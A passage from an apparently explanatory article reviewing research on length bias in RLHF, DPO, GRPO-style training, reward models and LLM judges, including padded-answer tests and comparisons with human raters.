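This reward is highest when the response matches a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. The policy trained on it beat the SFT model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF, and the two methods did about equally well on the other two datasets. With 500 comparisons the standard error is a little over 2 points, so the differences from ordinary RLHF may be noise.

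The simulated judges responded to more than length, as another of the paper's results shows. The SFT model wrote eight answers to each question, and only the longest was kept. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed the answers in some other way that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible, because repetitive text would be very unlikely under the starting model and so heavily penalized, leaving more detailed description as a less penalized way to fill space. When they removed the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%, which is consistent with this explanation.

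So training with the learned reward models improved these policies little more than training with a word count would have, at least as measured by the judges. The judges were language models and may have shared the reward models' bias, in which case their ratings would have understated real improvements unrelated to length. The models were also small by today's standards. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate than the 7-billion one, but that is a narrow range from which to predict the behaviour of much larger models.

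In another run, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness labels, which often favour short refusals. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with this reward did not make answers longer. This suggests that the effect of PPO on length depends much more on the reward than on the algorithm itself.

### Growth without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It begins with the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

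r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) drops out. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy and the starting model:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

DPO training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with β log(π/π_ref) acting as an implicit reward. Because DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, there is no reason to expect it to avoid the amplification by 1/β.

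Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. These differences are tiny compared with the spread of lengths, but the models trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average. A smaller β gave longer answers.

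Park and colleagues stress that the growth in length far exceeds the difference in the data, but the rough rule from the covariance formula makes this less surprising. At β = 0.1, the rule predicts that a difference of 3.9 tokens in dialogue leads to growth of 39 tokens, or about 50%, and that a difference of 2.7 tokens in summaries leads to growth of 27, or about 70%. In the dialogue run at that β, answers were nearly twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data, so the rule accounts for perhaps half of the growth there. Because the rule is crude and some of the dialogue responses came from models quite unlike Pythia, the comparison is too imprecise to show what caused the rest.

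Their explanation is that the implicit reward goes wrong on unfamiliar text. The reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained policy had written. This fits the worked example, in which the policy soon writes answers longer than almost any that labellers saw.

However, part of that correlation may be arithmetic, because an answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. When the policy writes the answer, each token adds a positive amount on average wherever the policy has moved away from its starting model, so a longer answer tends to have a higher total, whatever the policy learned. Park and colleagues' measurement can't separate this effect from a learned preference for length.

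The course of training is better evidence that DPO learns length early. In the same dialogue run, the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, peaked within the first tenth of a pass through the data and never improved afterwards, while length and KL divergence kept rising. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so the extra length should, if anything, have raised the win rate. With a length penalty added to the loss, the win rate instead rose steadily.

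Singhal and colleagues also tried DPO on their three datasets. Average length grew from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The growth was smaller than under PPO in every case, so removing the separate reward model may reduce the growth in length, but it doesn't prevent it.

Biased labels may not be the only cause. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a proof that DPO's optimization process is itself sensitive to length. This is plausible because the loss uses the log-probability of each response, which is a sum over tokens. A long response therefore contributes more terms than a short one and can change the policy more, even if its label is no more informative.

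### Newer reward models

Most of these experiments used reward models or datasets from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their training data, and *One Bias After Another* tested the results on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The ordinary correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordy versions 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the ordinary or the wordy version.

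None of the five reward models passed. The oldest design, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was its ordinary length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was made wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. By the covariance formula, a policy trained on such a reward model should write less, unless something else the model rewards is positively correlated with length.

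Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test in *Where and What to Reward?* because their main reward model is one of those five. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with the same PPO settings each time and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. They used no KL penalty, so only the limited amount of training limited how far the policy could move. The table shows the median length of the models' answers to the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval.

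| Training | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 668 |
| Verifier, on mathematics or multi-subject questions | 434–440 |
| Reward model, on mathematics questions | 400 |
| Reward model, on open-ended chat requests | 729 |

With the reward model, the policy's answers became longer as the training prompts became more open-ended. Training on mathematics questions with the reward model led to slightly shorter chat answers than training on them with a verifier, which is a program or model that checks a final answer against a known one. A reward model therefore doesn't always lengthen answers. The covariance formula suggests that this is because extra words do little to raise the score of a mathematics solution, whereas a fuller reply to a request for advice may well score higher.

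The size of the increase in length depends on the comparison. The model trained on chat requests wrote only 9% more than the base model, a much smaller increase than Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. But base models often ramble because they haven't been trained when to stop. Compared with the models trained with a verifier, the model trained on chat requests wrote about 65% more.

The longer answers also seem to have been better. After a correction for length and formatting, the model trained on chat requests scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an LLM judge, and the model trained with a verifier on mathematics scored 62.8. Yin and colleagues got the same ranking from a second judge. We can't tell from these results whether slightly shorter answers would have done just as well.

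### Reasoning models

Responses have also grown longer in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known case, gave steadily longer responses as training progressed. In this kind of training, no judge compares two responses. The reward is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the labels contain no preference for length that training could amplify.

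Length can still correlate with reward for a good reason. A model that checks its working, or tries a second method when the first fails, will write more and solve more problems. Many researchers interpreted the growth in length this way.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that some of the growth in response length comes from an error in how the training algorithm calculates the loss. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples several responses to each question and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It then divides each response's contribution to the loss by the response's length in tokens.

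Suppose two wrong responses each score −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing the score by length gives each token of the short response a penalty of 0.01 and each token of the long one a penalty of only 0.001, so training discourages long wrong responses less than short wrong ones. Among correct responses, the same division favours the short ones.

Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with another normalisation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using mathematics questions. Under both algorithms, length rose along with reward. Under GRPO it kept rising after the reward had almost stopped improving, while under Dr. GRPO it levelled off, and wrong responses became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that the early growth in length was at least partly useful, but that much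 of the later growth under GRPO was not.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias. In its experiments, training on both correct and incorrect responses led to longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, as one would expect if the weak penalty on long wrong responses causes the added length.

The error may also have affected ordinary RLHF. Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. One of them was TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used, so the code might have caused some of the growth in length they saw. But their harmlessness run presumably used TRL too, and its answers did not get longer, so the error is unlikely to explain most of the growth.

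*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that length bias has little effect in GRPO as long as correct and incorrect responses are roughly in balance. Training should favour shorter responses when most are correct and longer ones when most are wrong. The effect is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm.

Responses do not always get longer during training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters wrote shorter responses as they trained on programming tasks. Early in training, some of their responses were long and repetitive and reached the length limit before giving an answer, so shorter responses could earn more reward simply by finishing.

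*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports "length inertia" in a model with a trillion parameters, whose answers kept getting longer even on questions it already answered perfectly at the first attempt. This growth is hard to see as deeper reasoning, since those questions needed no more thought than the model had already given them. The paper attributes the growth partly to a loss that counts every token equally, which gives long responses more total influence. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but added little reward.

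Many newer training runs use a language model as the grader, which places them between RLHF and training on checkable answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports 32 sets of evaluations on legal and financial questions for models trained without an effective KL penalty. The average response grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900 in both, near the 5,000-token cap. By the end, the cap was cutting off between 35% and 96% of responses. This happened with every grading model.

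That result could come from a preference for length that the graders share, or from a feature of the training setup that all the runs shared. In a separate experiment on health questions, one small model's average response instead shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

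## Do language models used as judges prefer longer answers more than people do?

A language model that grades answers in a training run can pass on any preference it has for length to the model being trained. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than human labellers did, and a November 2026 study found the same for ten of its twelve judges. The strength of the preference varies a lot between models, and a few judges seem to have none.

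### How a judge works

The usual prompt for an LLM judge contains a question, two answers and an instruction to name the better answer or declare a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote an influential version for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to give a brief explanation before its verdict. They also told it, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." These instructions conflict to some extent, since an answer with more depth and detail usually needs more words.

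A judge can also score one answer at a time, and it can check answers against a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for scoring a single answer lists the same qualities but has no warning about length. In comparisons, many judges favour whichever answer comes first, so evaluators often run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

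Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. This supports using GPT-4 in evaluations, but it is weak evidence that length doesn't sway its verdicts. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so a judge could favour longer answers in close cases and still have high overall agreement with people.

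A developer can replace human labels by having the judge compare pairs of answers from the model being trained. The judge's choices become the preference labels for a reward model, and the rest of RLHF stays the same. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and its main attraction is its lower cost. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, paid about $0.05 per label, compared with about $0.75 for three minutes of a person's time.

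### Lists with every item twice

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased the items without adding information, and the researchers put the rephrased items in front of the original ones, so a list of five became a list of ten. A judge failed if it called the longer version better. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

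In one example, the padded answer defined each of two molecular biology processes twice. GPT-3.5 credited it with more detail, while GPT-4 identified the repetition and chose the original. The judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could recognise one.

This test controls content well, but repeated list items are a crude form of verbosity. They are easier to spot than a paragraph of needless background, so GPT-4's good result may not carry over to ordinary padding. With only 23 answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be from about 1% to 28%. People did not judge the padded lists, although it is hard to believe that nine in ten would have preferred them.

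### Disagreements with people

Saito and colleagues compared judges with people on a wider range of answers. They first had Vicuna-7B, a small open model, write 100 answers to each of three requests, such as one for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then chose between pairs of these answers, and when the lengths differed enough, it almost always chose the longer one. The researchers acknowledge that the longer answers may simply have been better.

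They therefore turned to Anthropic's dialogue data, in which people had already chosen the more helpful of two responses. They measured verbosity bias as

V = P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer).

A positive value means that the judge disagrees with people more often when people prefer the shorter response. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. If GPT-4 disagreed with 20% of the labels that favoured the longer response, it would have disagreed with almost 53% of those that favoured the shorter one, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

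But a score above zero doesn't by itself show that a judge favors longer responses more than people do. Suppose every pair is a close call and each person independently picks the longer response 55% of the time. A second person would disagree with 55% of the labels that favor the shorter response and 45% of those that favor the longer one, which gives V = 0.10 even though both people have the same preference.

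GPT-4's score is too high for this to explain it. Ignoring ties, a V of 0.328 means that GPT-4 chose the longer response more often than people did, unless people chose it at least 60% of the time. They probably didn't, since Park and colleagues found that the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data were only about four tokens longer on average. If people chose the longer response 55% of the time, then with the 20% disagreement rate from the example, GPT-4 would have chosen it in about 68% of pairs.

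The human labels are an unreliable standard, however, because the crowdworkers who made them often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. Some of GPT-4's disagreements with the labels may therefore have been improvements. Saito and colleagues reply that a judge that replaces labellers only has to reach the same conclusions as they do, whether or not the longer answer is more helpful. That is reasonable if the developer wants a cheaper substitute for human labels, but a judge that matched them perfectly would also reproduce people's length bias.

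The measure also treats a response that is one word longer the same as one three times as long. Saito and colleagues recommend plotting agreement against the difference in length as well, because opposite effects at small and large differences could cancel out.

### Padded answers and cut answers

Soumik's padded and truncated pairs need no human labels because the right verdict is known in advance. A judge should call a padded pair a tie and prefer the full answer in a truncated pair. In the 50 padded pairs, filler raised the average answer length from 64 words to 178. In the 25 truncated pairs, the full answers averaged 485 words, and each truncated copy stopped at the end of a sentence about 40% of the way through.

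Either test can mislead when used alone, as four hypothetical judges show. The padding score is again the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Imaginary judge | Padding score | Full answer chosen over cut copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | +1 | 100% |
| Always picks the shorter answer | −1 | 0% |
| Picks at random | about 0 | about 50% |
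| Responds only to content | 0 | 100% |

On the cut pairs, a judge that responds only to content can't be told apart from one that always picks the longer answer, and on the padded pairs it can't be told apart from one that picks at random.

Of the five real judges, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured padding. On the cut pairs, Llama chose the full answer 22 times out of 25, GPT-4o 24 times and the other three every time. These results show that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which had not favoured padding, were not careless and did not simply prefer short answers.

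The samples are small. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs, which could easily be chance. Llama chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter, so the difference between the two judges is probably real. The padded pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of them the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so a judge that preferred the longer answer in them was choosing the unpadded original.

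Formatting may explain part of what looks like a preference for length in ordinary comparisons. Soumik also had the judges compare the same content in plain prose and with headings, bullets and bold text. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, and GPT-4o preferred it slightly. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. If long answers tend to have more headings and lists, a judge that prefers formatted text will often choose the longer answer even if length itself doesn't affect its choice.

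### Spoken answers

In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested models that listen to speech. They made spoken versions of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. When users had rated two answers as a tie and one transcript was at least five tokens longer, every audio model tended to prefer the longer answer (p < 0.01 for each).

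Even so, GPT-4o-Audio ranked the competing systems almost as human voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Manakul and colleagues explain that the bias mostly affected close pairs, and ties made up only about 20% of the data. The bias also didn't favour particular systems. A judge's length bias gives a system no advantage if its answer is the longer one in half of its comparisons.

That condition may hold for a fixed group of systems, but it can fail if developers make one system wordier, either deliberately or unintentionally through RLHF. A judge that ranks existing systems well may therefore be a poor source of training labels.

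### Judges tested in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, conclude that verbosity bias has become a minor problem. They tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench and correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011. They recommend that evaluators who use standard pairwise prompts stop treating verbosity bias as a leading concern.

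These correlations look too small to be believable. Even if verdicts were unrelated to length, chance would typically move a correlation over MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons about 0.02 away from zero, yet all 21 values are between 0 and 0.011. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that answer length correlated strongly with win rate on MT-Bench for both human annotators and GPT-4. The newer judges agreed with people on 79–85% of the comparisons that people had not called ties, so much of that correlation should appear in their verdicts too.

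If the near-zero values were right, these judges would favour length far less than people do. An error in the analysis seems more likely, perhaps in how it combined the two orders of each pair, though this is a guess. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt and turned off reasoning for judges that normally reason before answering.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people more directly, using the same 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, including English, Hindi and Yoruba. Human annotators compared each pair on overall quality and four criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, taking 12 minutes per pair on average. Twelve LLM judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, judged each pair in both orders. Ten of the twelve favoured longer responses more often than the annotators did, by amounts that varied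 with the language and the criterion.

This is the best recent evidence that LLM judges favour longer responses more than people do, because it has a careful human baseline and covers many kinds of model. But it doesn't hold content fixed, and length partly depended on which model wrote the response. In Urdu, GPT-4o-mini's responses averaged 313 words, while the other four models averaged between 125 and 212. A judge that favoured GPT-4o-mini's responses for another reason would seem to favour length. That could well happen, since Mikhailov and colleagues also found that judges often favour responses from their own model family.

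*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a smaller comparison on questions about computer code, found a similar pattern but suggests a different cause. It subtracted people's scores from those of a panel of LLM judges, and the difference rose with answer length. The correlation was only 0.179, so length explained about 3% of the variation. The panel was stricter than people overall, scoring answers under 100 words an average of 4.85 points lower than people did and answers of 100 to 300 words 1.16 points lower. The judges may have been marking short answers down for omissions rather than rewarding padding.

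A judge's overall accuracy won't reveal this sort of bias, because accuracy depends on how often the biased choice is right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows this for judges of answers about images, which tend to choose the more informative answer even when it is wrong. They were right more than 65% of the time on a benchmark where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The paper also measures length bias, as accuracy when the longer answer is right minus accuracy when the shorter one is right. This is another form of Saito and colleagues' V.

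An untested judge probably still prefers longer answers somewhat more than people do, but this isn't certain. Two of the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* did not, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for padded answers under a plain prompt. The reward models in *One Bias After Another* also differed in the direction of their bias. We can't easily tell how much judges have improved since 2023, because nobody seems to have repeated the repetitive-list test on a large set of current models.

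### Telling the judge to ignore length

Evaluators can correct the verdicts afterwards, as AlpacaEval's developers do, but it is simpler to add an instruction to the judge's prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or truncating responses to a fixed length before judging. Truncation is a bad idea when answers differ in completeness. For example, if both answers in each of Soumik's cut pairs were truncated to the length of the shorter one, the two would be nearly identical, and a good judge would have to declare a tie.

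There is little evidence that the instruction works. Zheng and colleagues included it in their default prompt, and if they used that prompt for the repetitive lists, it failed almost every time with Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5. The parts of the prompt that Saito and colleagues print match Zheng and colleagues' wording, so GPT-4 probably had the instruction too when it scored 0.328. But neither team ran the same test without the instruction, so it may have helped a little.

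*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) has a better design for testing padding. One test pads the worse answer in 500 pairs and another pads the better answer in 500 pairs, both drawn from the same set of 533. Padding the worse answer catches only judges that prefer longer answers. A judge that prefers shorter ones would pass that test easily but make mistakes when the better answer was padded. The paper tests seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

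Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice, because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. If padding changes 9% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 3%, they count the effect of padding as 6 percentage points. Across twelve tests of different biases, two of which involve padding, the typed decision models were more biased than the 2026 LLM judges. But every judge was told to ignore length, so the study can't show how much that instruction changes their behaviour.

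Asking a judge to reason more carefully can increase its length bias. Soumik repeated the padding test with a prompt that required step-by-step analysis. In a third version, the judge also scored each answer on five criteria and saw each pair in both orders. The table shows the padding scores.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step | Step-by-step with criteria, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
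| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell under the most elaborate prompt, and GPT-4o went from neutral to a clear preference for padding. The criteria may partly explain this, since they included completeness and depth of reasoning but not conciseness. But they can't explain the rise when the prompt asked only for step-by-step analysis. Perhaps a judge that has to write out each answer's merits finds more to list for the longer one.

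The same elaborate prompt raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. This may be partly because Claude rated half as many pairs as ties, which would also give it more chances to favour the longer answer in the padded pairs. Still, a developer who chose the prompt with the highest agreement with human labels would have chosen one that made Claude favour padding more.

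The judge's explanations may not reveal the problem either, just as readers' ratings of the arguments did not in Wood and colleagues' persuasion experiment. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges can give reasons that fit their verdicts even when those verdicts differ from people's.

A better instruction might ask how well each answer uses its length, as Wu and colleagues did with book summaries. An evaluator could test it by running the padded and cut pairs with and without the instruction. If it works, the padding score should move towards zero, and the judge should still choose the full answer over the cut copy. An instruction to penalise length could easily push a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 too far towards short answers, and the cut pairs would show whether it had started to accept answers with missing content.

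## When is a preference for the longer answer right?

A preference for the longer answer is right when the extra text is useful to the person who asked, as it was in Soumik's cut pairs. Most real pairs are harder to assess because the longer answer often has both more content and more padding, and the judge usually isn't the person who asked.

### Information and desirability

Length may be only a surface sign of what judges like about an answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make this argument and split the quality of an answer y to a prompt x into two parts:

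quality(y | x) ∝ D(y | x) + H(y | x).

D is desirability, the probability that a judge will accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxic language, and by definition not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

Hu and colleagues measure information mass as an entropy. The method they follow builds a matrix from a language model's internal representations of the tokens and computes −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. The entropy is high when the tokens differ from one another in many ways, so repeating an answer doesn't increase it. They have no direct measure of desirability, so they vary it by telling the model that writes the answers to be, for example, illogical or offensive, while keeping the entropy about the same.

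In the main experiments, GPT-4 answered AlpacaEval's instructions and also judged the results against its own ordinary answers, so a change that made no difference would give a win rate of 50%. Answers pasted three times won fewer than half of their comparisons, as did answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of broad, unrelated details. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, the win rate rose with information mass, from 16.0% for concise answers to 65.8% for detailed ones.

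Twenty-five people who work with language models also compared these answers. They chose the detailed answers over the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time. They chose the concise answers over the ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, even less often than GPT-4 did.

These results don't show whether people and GPT-4 were responding to information or to length, since the detailed answers had more of both. The pasted copies separate the two, but they are a crude test because a judge can easily spot a whole answer repeated three times.

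More information is not always more useful. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same instructions in five length ranges. The table shows each range's win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length (words) | Entropy | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 20.7 |
| 355 | 414 | 47.3 |
| 541 | 435 | 62.6 |
| 708 | 447 | 71.2 |
| 913 | 456 | 67.0 |

Entropy rises with each row of the table, but the win rate falls in the last row. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. That is plausible, but it conflicts with their definition of desirability as independent of length. They don't measure desirability separately, so they could explain almost any result this way. Entropy is also a poor measure of usefulness, because irrelevant facts can raise it as much as relevant ones.

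In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone asked whether a tweet that called a woman an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of about 600 words to one of about 200, while people preferred the shorter one. Hu and colleagues use this example to argue for AdapAlpaca, their benchmark with reference answers of matched length, but it also suggests that the right length depends on the question.

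### The length a question needs

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to reward models. They argue that a request to "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for detail, while "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" needs a direct answer. A correction that removes the effect of length on every question would then also remove a legitimate preference for longer answers on some of them.

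Their reward model therefore calculates

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) × l(x, y),

where q is a quality score, l is a length score, and w is a weight that depends only on the prompt. All three come from small output layers on the same language model. Training pushes the correlation between q and the response's length towards zero and the correlation between l and length upwards. The combined score also has to predict the preference labels, so the model can learn a large w for prompts where people favour long answers and a small one elsewhere.

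The table shows the results on the WebGPT labels. The two blanket corrections are balancing the training pairs by length, and learning a separate length score and then discarding it.

| Reward model | Accuracy on labels (%) | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2 | 0.51 |
| Balanced training pairs | 59.1 | −0.11 |
| Length score discarded | 57.9 | −0.07 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | −0.02 |

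Both blanket corrections lowered accuracy, which Bu and colleagues take as evidence that length has a legitimate influence. But removing a bias that the labellers share also lowers accuracy on their labels, so a drop of three or four points could come from removing a sound preference, a bias or some of each.

Bu and colleagues also report results for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data, but they sorted the pairs by whether the longer answer had won, not by the kind of question, so those results can't show that some questions need longer answers. In four further tests with other datasets or base models, the adaptive model was always more accurate than both blanket corrections, but less accurate than the uncorrected model in three.

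A comparison of Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice is better evidence, because it groups the data by subject. The adaptive model relied more on length in forums where people's ratings tracked length more closely, and it matched these differences between forums better than the other reward models did.

Bu and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the adaptive reward model produced answers about 13% shorter than those of the policy trained with the uncorrected one. GPT-4o still rated the shorter policy's answers better in 37% of comparisons and worse in 28%, with the rest tied, so a preference for length probably doesn't explain the result.

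### What experts prefer

If people preferred longer answers only because they read carelessly, experts who took their time should show a weaker preference. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare answers to Reddit questions. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph to justify each choice.

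The experts chose the longer answer in 68% of 129 pairs. The contractors who labelled WebGPT's answers chose the longer one in 52% of comparisons between a human answer and a model answer, and in 57% of comparisons between two model answers. The two groups judged different answers to different questions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of expertise. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that only careless judges favour length.

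Xu and colleagues also analysed 50 written justifications from each group. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 for the contractors, and treated completeness as decisive 12 times, compared with 6. The contractors more often based their choice on conciseness or on specific details. Some preferred short, direct answers that left out part of what the question required.

One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred an answer that gave both a hormonal and an environmental cause over one that gave a single theory, and added that both answers had missed genetics. The expert was judging scope, in Robertson and Walker's sense, rather than length. But the environmental cause, that the sides of the head get less sun, looks doubtful, so even an expert may give an answer credit for an extra point that adds little.

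An expert may also want more detail than the person who asked. Many of the questions came from a forum whose users request explanations simple enough for a five-year-old, and an expert might look for a complication that such a reader doesn't need. But the experts seem to have kept the reader in mind, since ease of understanding was the most common decisive reason for both groups.

### Raters who didn't ask the question

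Most preference labels come from people with much less time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 per pair to rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than about 85 seconds on a pair, enough to read about 340 words at 240 words a minute. Reading two of GPT-4's ordinary AlpacaEval answers once, without checking anything, would take three minutes.

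A rater who has to skim can tell whether an answer is full and confident more easily than whether it is correct. Other crowdworkers in the experiment looked specifically for errors and reported factual mistakes in 4.3% of ordinary responses. When the researchers carefully checked a sample, they found mistakes in 20.3%. Among responses written in an assertive tone, the crowdworkers reported mistakes in 2.2% and the researchers in 24.6%. The crowdworkers also missed most of the repetition in assertive responses, reporting it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

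Responses in a cautious tone tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers found mistakes in only 12.5% of them. Crowdworkers reported mistakes in 7.1%, a higher rate than they reported for ordinary responses. The researchers' figures come from at most about 60 responses per tone, and the crowdworkers may have distrusted the caution rather than the brevity. Either way, training a policy on the crowdworkers' judgements would do little to encourage fewer, safer claims.

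The overall ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. Hosking and colleagues connect this with a principle from the philosophy of language that a speaker should be as informative as necessary but no more. But the raters couldn't easily judge how much was necessary, because they were told to imagine that they had sent the prompt and say how happy they would be with the response. A person with no plans to make sloe gin may not know which details of a recipe would help. Raters are also paid to read long answers, unlike users, who give up their own time to do so.

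Raters also differ from one another. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predicted the winner in seven preference datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the differences between responses into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each one. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the win rate with the difference in length held constant.

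In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. Raters in another dataset also preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. In Anthropic's dialogue data, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question was associated with a win rate 7 points higher. These correlations don't show that the features caused the choices.

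The result for clarifying questions suggests how ordinary comparisons could favour unnecessary text. If a request is unclear, a short question may be the best reply, but it can look unhelpful beside an answer that guesses what the user meant, because the rater never sees how the conversation would have continued.

### When a few words are enough

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, January 2026) introduced YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts that need only a brief reply. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty messages, such as "help" or a row of dots; 126 are factual questions with one short answer; and 118 ask for a single line of code.

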